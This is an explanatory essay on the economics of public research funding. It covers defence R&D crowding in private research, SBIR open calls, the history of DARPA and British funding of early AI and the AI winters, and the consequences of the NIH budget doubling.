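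The variation in defence R&D spending comes from events such as the end of the Cold War, the change of government in Spain in 1996, and Japan's decision to build surveillance satellites after North Korean missile tests. The clearest case is the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which American defence R&D rose by 52 percent between 2001 and 2004. Private research in aerospace and in information and communication technology, measured relative to output, had moved in line with research in other industries before the attacks, but then rose much faster.

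The 2019 version shows how much the estimates vary. For a 10 percent rise in public funding:

| | Rise in private research |
|---|---|
| OECD industries, simple comparison | 1.6% |
| OECD industries, using predicted defence R&D | 4.3% |
| French industries, using predicted defence R&D | 3.5% |
| French firms, using predicted defence R&D | 1.2% |

The simple comparison gives a smaller effect, possibly because governments tend to support industries whose own research is weakening, or because of errors in the data. The 4.3 percent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 8 percent, and the interval for French firms just includes zero. The results are therefore stronger evidence against large-scale displacement than for any particular figure.

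### Converting a percentage into money

These estimates are elasticities. To turn one into money, multiply it by the ratio of private to public spending:

extra private money per extra unit of public money = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

If public spending is 10 and private spending is 40, one more unit of public money is a 10 percent rise. Private spending then goes up by 5 to 6 percent of 40, which is 2 to 2.4 units. The same elasticity can give very different amounts of money, as these cases from the 2019 version show:

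| | Elasticity | Private spending per unit of public spending | Extra private money per extra unit of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average OECD industry | 0.43 | about 11.5 | about 5 |
| French firms | 0.12 | about 7 | 0.85 |
| American aerospace, 2002 | 0.43 | 1.24 | 0.54 |

Moretti and colleagues reported the first of these results as $5 of private research for every public dollar. The figure is high mainly because public money is a small part of research spending in the average industry. In American aerospace, where the government paid for nearly half of the research in 2002, the same elasticity implies only 54 cents. An agency that already dominates a field's research funding should expect an effect closer to the one in aerospace.

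An elasticity is also more reliable for small changes than for large ones. Moretti and colleagues calculated that without its $3 billion of defence money, American aerospace would have spent $1.6 billion less of its own on research. They multiplied a 70 percent cut in public funding by the elasticity, but their equation is in logarithms, and applying it exactly would give a fall of about $2.2 billion. No American government in the period made a cut close to 70 percent, so the data can't show which figure is more accurate.

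### Could firms be responding to expected orders?

The method assumes that a bigger defence research budget affects private research only by paying for more public research. That assumption fails if firms are responding to the prospect of sales. After September 2001, an aircraft company might have spent more on research because it expected the Air Force to buy more planes, even if it never received a research contract.

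To test whether expected demand explained their results, Moretti and colleagues controlled for industries' later output and, where they had the data, for other military spending, and the results changed little. They also checked whether the military wage bill and purchases of non-research equipment predicted private R&D. Both should rise when a country rearms, so if demand were driving the results, private R&D should rise with them, but it didn't. The researchers still write that they cannot completely rule out a role for expected demand.

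These tests work better for existing equipment than for whatever the research is meant to produce. A development contract also raises the prospect of later orders, and none of the tests can separate the effect of that prospect from the effect of the research money. There is some evidence that the prospect matters. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca showing that American research contracts increase private R&D because they may lead to later orders without competition.

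This is a valid reason for private research to rise when a defence ministry funds the work, but it means the estimate may be too high for an agency that gives grants and never buys the result.

### Staff, pay and other countries

Moretti and colleagues found that the number of research staff rose, so the extra private money did not go entirely into higher salaries. In the 2019 version of their paper, a 10 percent rise in public funding raised research employment by 5.6 percent in OECD industries, 3.9 percent in French industries and 1.1 percent in French firms. The French results are statistically significant, while the OECD result is borderline. Employment of other staff rose by less in the OECD data, perhaps because new projects could share existing laboratories.

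Average research pay seemed to rise as well, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Moretti and colleagues took this as a sign that an industry can easily hire researchers from other industries or countries. But pay may also have risen moderately, with the data too noisy to show it. They measured pay by dividing the cost of research staff by the number of staff, so a firm that raised its senior engineers' pay while hiring many lower-paid juniors could appear to have left pay unchanged. In the abstract of the 2019 version, they wrote that the extra spending reflected more research employment, "not just higher labor costs", but they dropped this sentence from the published abstract.

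Public research in one country also seems to encourage private research in the same industry elsewhere. Moretti and colleagues gave more weight to research in countries that were closer in geography, income, technology or other respects. Depending on the measure of closeness, a 10 percent rise in weighted public research abroad went with a 1.6 to 10 percent rise in private research at home, except when closeness was defined by levels of education. Private research abroad had either no effect or a negative one, as if companies were yielding to foreign rivals. Moretti and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because public research is more basic, or because governments more often require firms to publish the results.

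The study's evidence on spillovers between countries is weaker because it used predicted defence spending only for a country's own public research and took its neighbours' spending as given. If two neighbouring countries both increase support for chemicals because they see the same opportunity, their companies may also invest more for that reason, and the result would look like a spillover.

### Appropriations and productivity

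*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* reports modest productivity gains from increased private research. In the 2019 version, the American defence build-up after 2001 added an estimated 0.006 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) looked for effects on the whole American economy in *The Returns to Government R&D*. In the 1947 to 2019 budgets of the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, NASA, the NIH and the NSF, they found 257 large changes, defined as rises of at least 5 percent or falls of at least 2.5 percent in a year. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each change had happened. They set aside 46 that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus package, and kept others, such as Nixon's "war on cancer" and Reagan's military build-up. They then followed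 productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

Productivity changed little for several years after research funding outside defence rose. Productivity then grew slowly, and the increase was clearest after 8 to 15 years. After a funding increase large enough to add 1 percent to the total stock of government research, business productivity was eventually about 0.2 percent higher. The numbers of researchers, patents and science doctorates also increased.

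Their 140 to 210 percent return, mentioned in the section on Apollo, follows from a related estimate. After removing the contribution of public infrastructure, they found that 1 percent more government research raises business output by about 0.11 percent. The stock of government research averaged about 6.6 percent of GDP, so one extra dollar of it raises annual output by roughly 0.11 ÷ 0.066, or $1.67.

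Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research produced any lasting rise in productivity within 15 years. They don't rule out an effect, because their estimates were very imprecise and the benefits may take longer to appear. One explanation they offer is secrecy, though it can only be a partial one if Howell and colleagues are right that the vast majority of defence R&D is unclassified. Another is that increases in defence R&D funding pay mostly for development work at companies, while increases in other government R&D funding pay for more basic research and more work at universities and government laboratories.

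The two studies seem to disagree about defence. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy calculates from the results of Moretti and colleagues that a lasting 1 percent rise in an industry's defence research raises productivity by 0.08 percent in the long run. Fieldhouse and Mertens found a larger gain for other research but a smaller one for defence. Clancy suggests that the predicted defence spending may partly reflect civilian research, because the two tend to rise together within countries.

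Timing may explain the difference in private investment. Moretti and colleagues compared private research with the previous year's public research. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private research rises after an increase in defence funding, and rises more than after a civilian increase, but later falls back. A company might hire engineers when a defence build-up begins and let them go when it ends, which would look like strong crowding in for the first few years.

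Most of the extra dollars in Fieldhouse and Mertens's civilian increases went to NASA, with the NIH second. Yet Kantor and Whalley found no productivity gain among the manufacturers that worked on the Moon landing. The national gain may have come through other industries, or from the NIH and NSF money that often rose at the same time, but a national total can't separate these possibilities. Clancy also points out that Sputnik's launch may have persuaded Congress that space research was likely to succeed, in which case the money went where returns were already going to be high. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to allow for this by controlling for share prices in innovative industries.

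### Open calls and narrow ones

How an agency words its request can also affect private investors' decisions. The US Air Force's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme gives grants to small firms. A firm first wins a small award to test an idea and can then apply for a larger one to demonstrate it. Traditionally the Air Force specified what it wanted in great detail. One call was for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Another, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, was for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". From 2018 the Air Force also held open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

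Howell and colleagues compared the two using applications from 2,283 firms that had not won an SBIR award before. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and the Air Force funded those that ranked above a cutoff. The researchers could therefore compare firms that barely won with firms that barely lost.

| Effect of winning, in percentage points | Open call | Narrow call |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 | no positive effect |
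| Chance of venture capital investment | +12 | no positive effect |
| Chance of a patent | +8.9 | no positive effect |
| Chance of another SBIR award | no effect | higher |

The effect on venture capital is nearly 1.8 times the average rate in the sample. The only effect of a narrow award was to make a firm more likely to win another grant from the same programme. Policymakers regard this as a drawback because it keeps the money among a small group of firms.

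The difference between open and narrow calls remained when Howell and colleagues controlled for the applicants' age, size and technology, which suggests that it did not arise only because open calls attracted better companies. Applicants to open calls were younger and more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley. But open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to narrow calls, and the less specific narrow calls did increase patenting. Howell and colleagues think an open call lets a company offer the military something it is already developing for private customers. If the company wins, it can show investors that a very large buyer is interested. This is the same mechanism Lichtenberg described, except that here investors provide the money.

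These results call for some caution, partly because Jason Rathje, who co-wrote the study with three others, worked for the Air Force. The study follows firms only to early 2023, which is too early to judge the quality of the technologies. Venture capital is also not the same as research spending. Investors who back an award winner may have passed over another start-up, so comparing winners with losers does not show whether total investment rose. Open calls may also suit software or drones better than nuclear submarines, which have no civilian market. Howell and colleagues found larger effects among firms outside the traditional defence sectors.

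The military has largely accepted the argument for open calls. The Air Force has aimed to put 80 percent of its SBIR money into them, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department to hold them. Congress has since renewed SBIR until the 2031 fiscal year, and the Air Force and Space Force opened new competitions in spring 2026, as Clouse (2026) reported in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*.

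### When public science replaces company research

Some public research does reduce what companies do themselves. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) divides public science into knowledge, trained people and inventions, and examines how each affects research at established American firms, which do more than three-quarters of all business R&D.

Arora and colleagues also needed changes in funding that were unrelated to a company's prospects, so they used the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set agency budgets. When a change in a subcommittee's membership moves money towards one agency, firms whose technology is close to that agency's research are more exposed to the funding change than other firms.

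The three parts of public science had different effects. People trained at universities made companies more innovative. Inventions from universities and public institutes replaced companies' own inventions and reduced their demand for research staff and projects. Published knowledge by itself had little or no effect. The team's later journal article, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, again concluded that university science affects companies mainly through doctoral graduates and patents.

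Arora and colleagues suggest that start-ups caused the fall. A university patents an invention, a start-up brings it to market, and an established firm working on something similar decides its own project is no longer worth continuing. The possibility of synthetic penicillin discouraged drug companies from building plants during the war for much the same reason.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that companies can easily use published science in their own laboratories. It is weaker evidence that total private research falls, because the study covers established firms and start-ups also do research. If a start-up takes over a line of research from a large company, the large company's research budget shrinks, but the country may lose no research overall.

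The findings on university research don't contradict the defence results. A defence contract usually pays a company to do the research, so the company gains the skills and may get the later orders. University research creates skills and inventions that initially belong to people or institutions outside the company. A programme that pays mainly for doctoral training should therefore help existing companies, while one that pays for patentable inventions at universities may create competition for them.

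### Fitting crowding in together with higher wages

Moretti and colleagues found that public research money increases private research spending, and Goolsbee found that much of public research money goes into higher pay. Both can be true, since a firm can increase its research budget by 5 percent and spend some of the increase on paying its existing engineers more.

Take the earlier example, with public spending of 10 and private spending of 40. Public spending rises by 10 percent and private spending by 5.5 percent, the middle of the published range, so total spending goes from 50 to 53.2. Suppose also that pay makes up two-thirds of the cost of research and that it rises equally for everyone. Dividing the new spending by the rise in costs gives the amount of research it buys:

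| Rise in researchers' pay | Rise in private research actually done | Rise in all research actually done | Share of the extra money that buys more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 100% |
| 2% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 78% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 46% |

Spending is the same in every row, and private research would actually shrink only if pay rose by more than about 8 percent.

The middle row is close to the two-thirds to three-quarters implied by Goolsbee's correction. The bottom row is plausible for some occupations, since the estimates Romer quoted for physicists and aeronautical engineers in the early 1980s were at least that high. The figures for most occupations were much lower, so a firm that employs many kinds of researcher would be nearer the top of the table.

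Moretti and colleagues found that research staff grew, but there are few extra engineers to hire in the short run, so some of the new staff probably came from other industries. If an aerospace company hires engineers from a car maker, research employment in aerospace goes up, and pay may rise a little in both industries. A study of funded industries would include the aerospace company's gain, and the car maker's loss can make the gap between the two industries look even larger.

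There is some evidence that defence funding does more than shift private research budgets between industries. When Moretti and colleagues ignored the differences between industries and used only changes in each country's total defence research, the effect on private spending was about the same or slightly larger. It should have been smaller if funded industries had simply taken research away from the others. But this check also measures spending, so it doesn't show how much of the national increase went into pay.

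The effect of government research funding depends partly on how long it lasts. Fieldhouse and Mertens found more researchers and more science doctorates in the years after civilian research funding rose, so a long programme should gradually produce more research for the same money as new people qualify.

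## Computing and early AI: a field built, redirected and cut by public agencies

The defence contracts in the previous section mostly went to existing industries. But the Defense Department paid for research in artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that can understand language, learn and solve problems, before there was an AI industry to compete with it for staff. For about twenty years, a few officials in one agency had more influence than any company over who could work on AI in the United States.

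Private money came first. In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College, and it gave them $7,500. Two of them, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, were young academic mathematicians. The others worked for Bell Labs and IBM. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, says the two companies gave the academics a standing they might otherwise have lacked. But IBM soon became less enthusiastic about AI, and around 1960 an internal company report argued strongly against broad support for it.

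Small amounts of military money kept the work going. The Air Force and the Navy supported Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at what is now Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Under a verbal agreement, a military-funded electronics laboratory at MIT gave McCarthy and Minsky a room, a secretary, two programmers and a card-punching machine. In return, they supervised some of the laboratory's six mathematics students.

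### How ARPA built the field

In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had set up after Sputnik, opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The office's budget grew from $9 million that year to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970, according to the National Research Council. By comparison, NASA at its peak spent about $16 million a day. ARPA could dominate computer science with so little money because the field was tiny and had few other funders.

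The budget covered all kinds of computing, and AI had no line of its own until about 1969, so AI's share is hard to work out. But Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share a computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, or roughly $770,000. ARPA also paid for Newell and Simon's work and made Stanford a third centre after McCarthy moved there in 1963. From 1966, a group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built a mobile robot called Shakey.

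ARPA attached few conditions to its money. Newell recalled that once it arrived, "we did what we thought was right with it". A programme manager with an idea had to convince only the head of the computing office and the head of the agency, with no outside peer review. ARPA funded teams because other agencies already funded individuals. Robert Taylor, who ran the office in the late 1960s, could not remember ever funding an individual's work.

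The senior people in these teams had moved from other subjects. McCarthy and Minsky came from mathematics, and Simon from political science and economics. Newell's doctorate, the first in AI at Carnegie, came from the business school. The students were closer to being new entrants to research. ARPA's contracts ran for several years, long enough for a student to count on finishing a doctorate, and the agency held conferences just for graduate students. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995.

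According to the National Research Council, federal money supported about 56 percent of graduate students in the leading computer science and electrical engineering departments (MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley) between 1985 and 1995, compared with 14 to 20 percent nationally. Most of the students ARPA trained could not expect to stay at the few laboratories it favoured. They took jobs at other universities and in companies, and brought the laboratories' methods with them.

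Concentrating money this way was normal for the time. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal R&D money in the 1950s, and MIT and Stanford received a disproportionate share, according to an article on early AI in *Communications of the ACM*. But in AI, the people giving and receiving the money were unusually close. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to run the project. They found little evidence that anyone enriched themselves, and even researchers outside the circle generally thought ARPA had spent the money well. They worried more that a small group with a shared view of the field would rarely hear from people with other views.

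### The first reversal

The Mansfield Amendment, which had hurt university physics, had a milder effect on AI. Congress repealed it within a year, but the Defense Department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972 when Congress added "Defense" to its name, now had to justify AI research by its military uses. It did so partly by changing how it presented the research to Congress. Lawrence Roberts, Taylor's successor, said that officials wrote their submissions to stress the possible impact of the research and play down the theory.

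George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, asked for milestones, a measure of success and a "mid-term" exam for every project. AI researchers told him that his job was to get the money to good people without asking questions, and he refused. Roland and Shiman report that during his tenure the computing office's share of basic research fell from about 60 percent to about 40 percent, while its total budget stayed flat. The National Research Council dates the change earlier, reporting that applied work already took more than half of the budget at the start of the 1970s.

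The National Science Foundation replaced only part of what the military dropped. Its computing office raised spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, but it lost its education programmes in the same period.

The most visible cut was to speech research. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to build a system that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The system was meant to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a restricted subject. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to this target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test performance. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the planned second five years.

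James and Janet Baker moved as graduate students from Rockefeller University to Carnegie Mellon because DARPA was funding speech research there. Most of their colleagues were trying to give computers rules of grammar and knowledge of the subject under discussion, but the Bakers relied on statistics alone, such as how often one word follows another. They finished their doctorates in 1975 and joined IBM, which kept investing in speech research after DARPA stopped. In 1979 they left for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, and when Exxon stopped working on speech, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA became one of its customers in 1986.

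### The Lighthill report

Britain's reversal was sharper. The Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted help deciding which to support. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy notes that Lighthill claimed no previous familiarity with the field. Lighthill spent two months on the assessment and called the result a "highly personal view".

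The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which prints Lighthill's survey of AI with replies from other scientists, divides the field into three kinds of work. Lighthill approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read print, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. The third kind, which he called building robots, was supposed to connect the other two. He thought it had produced little and that, without it, AI was not a single subject. In his view, automation belonged with engineering and brain models belonged with biology.

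British academics and their funders suffered a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade, according to a later overview published with the report. The next attempt at a large programme followed a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, Britain's response to a new Japanese computer project.

The Lighthill report's effect in America is less certain. The Defense Department set up its own panel to review DARPA's AI work, and money then moved away from robotics, which hurt SRI. The National Research Council cites one historian who sees Lighthill's influence in this, but also quotes Saul Amarel, a later head of DARPA's computing office, who said the report "didn't affect this country". Heilmeier was already pushing DARPA in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much difference the report made.

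### Strategic Computing

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a programme that spent an extra $1 billion over ten years on chips, computer design and AI software. Roland and Shiman wrote its main history, which DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before they finished. They never got full access to the agency's records, though former staff gave them many documents.

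Strategic Computing was partly a reply to Japan. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in cars and consumer electronics. But Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had been trying since 1979 to restore its budget for basic research, and thought that several technologies were ready to advance. Competition from Japan and President Reagan's military build-up gave him arguments that Congress would listen to.

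DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to promise particular machines, though Kahn did not. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper's promises were a large part of why he succeeded in selling the programme to Washington. The official plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage battles.

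The plan was also meant to produce more AI scientists by paying for more graduate students. But industry received a far larger share of the money than in the 1960s, nearly half by one National Research Council estimate and 60 percent by another. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI were established defence companies.

The effect on federal spending was large, as these National Research Council figures show, in millions of dollars:

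| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Part from Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| DARPA basic AI research | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| DARPA applied AI research | 56 | 78 | 138 | 136 | 151 |

Private investors followed. Much of their money went into expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and into the expensive computers that ran them, known as LISP machines after the programming language that AI researchers used. This crowding in did not last. Expert systems often failed when knowledge or working practices changed slightly, and cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for LISP machines. DARPA had helped to create both the LISP machine industry and the workstations that replaced it. Many of those workstations came from Sun Microsystems,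 whose first design grew out of a DARPA project at Stanford. Universities spending DARPA money accounted for 80 percent of Sun's sales in its first year.

The contractors also struggled to meet the milestones for the three military machines. In November 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over the computing office. He doubted that expert systems would lead to anything like general intelligence, and DARPA's basic AI research fell by 18 percent the next year. Over the following years, the programme's managers dropped machine intelligence as the goal, kept the parts that were working, especially computers that use many processors at once, and renamed the effort "high performance computing". Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the promised machine intelligence but produced some remarkable technical successes.

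In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of their book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had backed networking instead. The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because the web runs on the internet, and Kahn helped design the internet's basic rules while managing DARPA's networking research in the 1970s.

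### Japan's Fifth Generation

The Japanese project was smaller than the American reaction might suggest. The ministry opened an institute in Tokyo in 1982 with about 40 researchers, nearly all on loan from eight electronics companies and two large national laboratories. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, wanted people under 35. The researchers usually returned to their employers after a few years, so the project redirected their work only temporarily. American companies had lent engineers to the wartime radar laboratory in much the same way. The Japanese government spent roughly $400 million over the decade, less than half the cost of Strategic Computing.

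Fuchi's team committed to one approach, in which computers reason by applying rules of logic, and designed special parallel machines to do it quickly. The machines worked, but ordinary chips improved so fast that special hardware lost most of its advantage, as the makers of LISP machines also discovered. Few people outside the project wanted to write programs in its language. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The engineers returned to their companies with experience of parallel computing, which was probably the project's most useful result.

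DARPA had funded many technologies, so it could drop AI and keep parallel computing. The Japanese institute had tied its hardware and software to a single method, which left it with fewer alternatives.

### Did funding cuts cause the AI winters?

Many histories of AI attribute the field's two "AI winters", a slump in the mid-1970s and another from about 1987, to cuts in public funding. But funders may have cut back because the methods had stopped improving, in which case the cuts were more a result of the slumps than their cause.

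American AI funding fell in some areas in the 1970s but did not collapse overall. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, although funding for speech and robotics was cut heavily. The number of new computer science doctorates stopped growing between 1976 and 1982. Defence support for mathematics and computer science had reached its lowest point in two decades in 1975, and fewer grants for new students then would have meant fewer doctorates several years later. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but these figures cover all of computer science and cannot show what happened in AI.

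The timing of the second AI winter suggests that funding cuts were not its main cause. The market for LISP machines collapsed around 1987, while federal spending on AI was still rising toward its 1988 level of $274 million, the highest in the table. Companies gave up on expert systems because of their own experience with them, before any large cut in total federal spending on AI. DARPA's later retreat probably prolonged the slump.

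Britain is better evidence that funding matters. British and American researchers were using much the same methods in 1973, but only the British lost most of their support. Over the next decade, American groups developed expert systems and turned them into products, while Britain had no major AI programme. The comparison is rough, because American AI was much larger to begin with and Lighthill's doubts had some basis, as progress in speech recognition and machine translation had been disappointing everywhere. Still, it suggests that a cut in one country can move a field abroad even when that country's methods are no worse than those used elsewhere.

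Speech research points to a third explanation, that some methods were sound but the computers were too slow. At IBM, the Bakers' program could recognise a vocabulary of 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1997 Dragon sold a program for personal computers that handled 23,000 words of continuous speech. It grew out of the statistical approach the Bakers had developed at Carnegie Mellon. More money in 1976 would have kept more people working on speech, but could not have given them the computers of 1997. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly suggests that many of Strategic Computing's goals were premature.

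The cuts seem to explain which groups shrank and where the remaining researchers worked, but they are less useful for explaining why AI disappointed people. Industry kept using AI during the second winter. The number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though new rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase. Companies were putting AI techniques into larger products and often no longer called them AI.

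### Neural networks and the value of several funders

Neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, were marginal for most of this period. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. The Navy had paid for an early version, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book proving that the simplest such networks could not learn certain basic patterns. The laboratories that ARPA favoured mostly worked on rules and symbols, and neural networks received little funding in the 1970s.

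Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh when the Lighthill report came out. Lighthill had approved of computer models of nerve networks as a branch of brain science, but Hinton still had trouble finding support in Britain and moved to California in 1978. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a now famous paper showing that networks with several layers could learn useful internal representations. They thanked two funders, the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation, but not DARPA or the National Science Foundation.

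Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a mostly publicly funded body that supports small groups of scientists, helped bring him there. In 2004 it backed a new programme under Hinton that connected him with other neural-network researchers, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, about what Strategic Computing had spent in a day. In 2012 Hinton and two students used a large neural network to win a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google hired all three the next year, when AI researchers were starting to move into companies.

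It is easy to read too much into the Canadian grants, which people remember because neural networks succeeded. Small funders also supported many ideas that went nowhere. DARPA had taken some interest in neural networks in the late 1980s before moving on. The 2012 system also depended on a huge collection of labelled photographs and on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games, so ten times as much money in 1990 might have changed little. The small grants kept a few capable people working on the subject until the data and computers arrived.

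An unfashionable approach is more likely to survive when several funders judge it independently. Suppose each funder has an 80 percent chance of rejecting an approach that would eventually work. With one funder, the approach has a 20 percent chance of surviving. With five that decide independently, the chance that all reject it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so its chance of surviving rises to about 67 percent. If all five take advice from the same people, they will tend to reject the same ideas, and the chance of survival may be little better than 20 percent. ARPA's computing office recruited most of its managers from the researchers it funded, so splitting it into five offices with the same recruits would have helped much less than a foundation in Toronto did.

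## Biomedical research: the doubled NIH budget and the price of changing a scientist's subject

Biomedical research is a larger and more established profession than AI was in the 1960s, but American universities depend on the NIH to fund it almost as heavily as AI researchers depended on ARPA. Most academic biologists need to win the NIH's main project grant, the R01, to sustain a career. It pays for a laboratory's students and postdoctoral researchers as well as its experiments, and universities often expect scientists to renew it before giving them a permanent post.

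### Five years of growth, then none

In 1998 members of both parties in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration decided to do it in five. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003. It then grew by 3 percent in 2004, 2.2 percent in 2005 and not at all in the next two years. After inflation, the 2007 budget was worth 6.6 percent less than the 2004 budget. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* because Congress was considering a similar increase for physics and engineering.

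Their figures for R01 and equivalent grants show how quickly the gains disappeared:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people new to NIH funding | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
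| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006 the NIH awarded fewer of these grants than in 1998, although it had about twice as much money. One reason is that it had increased the average new grant from $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. Another is that most grants run for several years, so when the budget stopped growing, the NIH had already promised much of it to people who had won grants during the boom.

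Applications kept rising after the money levelled off. Freeman and Van Reenen explain part of this with a model of a scientist who needs one grant and can write one proposal or two. Each proposal costs *c* to write and has a chance *p* of winning a grant worth *V*. The second proposal makes a difference only if it succeeds and the first one fails, so it is worth writing when

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

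Suppose a grant is worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal, and a second proposal matters only if the first fails. For a star scientist with a 90 percent chance of success, the expected gain from a second proposal is only 0.9 times the effort, so the star writes one. If tighter budgets lower that chance to 70 percent, the gain rises to 2.1 times the effort, and the star writes two. Other scientists then have more proposals to review and less time to review them. The NIH's records fit this account. Between 2003 and 2007, the average number of submissions it took to win a new grant rose from 1.7 to 2.1, and the share of winners who succeeded on the first attempt fell from 51 to 28 percent.

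But most of the increase in applications came from more people applying in a given year. According to the study's appendix, applications rose by 18 percent from 2003 to 2006, and the number of applicants rose by 15 percent. Some of these applicants had lost a grant or failed to get one the year before. Others were applying for the first time, and many of them had probably trained in laboratories that the doubling paid for.

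### Why the shortage follows the boom

Senior biologists rely on graduate students and postdocs for most of the hands-on work. When they get more grants they hire more trainees, and some years later those trainees want grants of their own. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the process with a formula that economists normally use for machinery:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

Here *K*ₜ is the number of scientists doing research in year *t*, *I*ₜ is the number who enter that year, and *δ* is the share who leave each year. Rearranging the equation gives the number of newcomers the field has room for, *I*ₜ = *K*ₜ − (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁. Once it stops growing, even a large field needs only enough newcomers to replace those who leave.

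Suppose a field has 1,000 grants, each supporting one senior scientist and one trainee. Training takes five years, so 200 trainees finish each year. Five percent of the senior scientists retire each year, which frees grants for 50 of the 200. The government then adds 100 grants a year for five years and stops. Laboratories take on 300 trainees a year instead of 200, and the first larger class finishes in year 6.

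| | Trainees finishing | Grants open to newcomers | Share who can get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Year 1 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Year 5 | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Year 6, if the number of grants stays level | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| Year 6, if inflation removes 2% of the grants | 300 | 45 | 15% |

Someone who joins a laboratory in year 1 sees three-quarters of the finishing trainees get their own grants. Five years later, only a quarter of that person's class can get one, even though the government has made no cuts and the field has grown by half. If those who miss out stay and keep applying, the success rate falls further. In the cobweb model of the physics market, a glut arises because students respond to high pay, but here the laboratories' demand for staff is enough to produce one.

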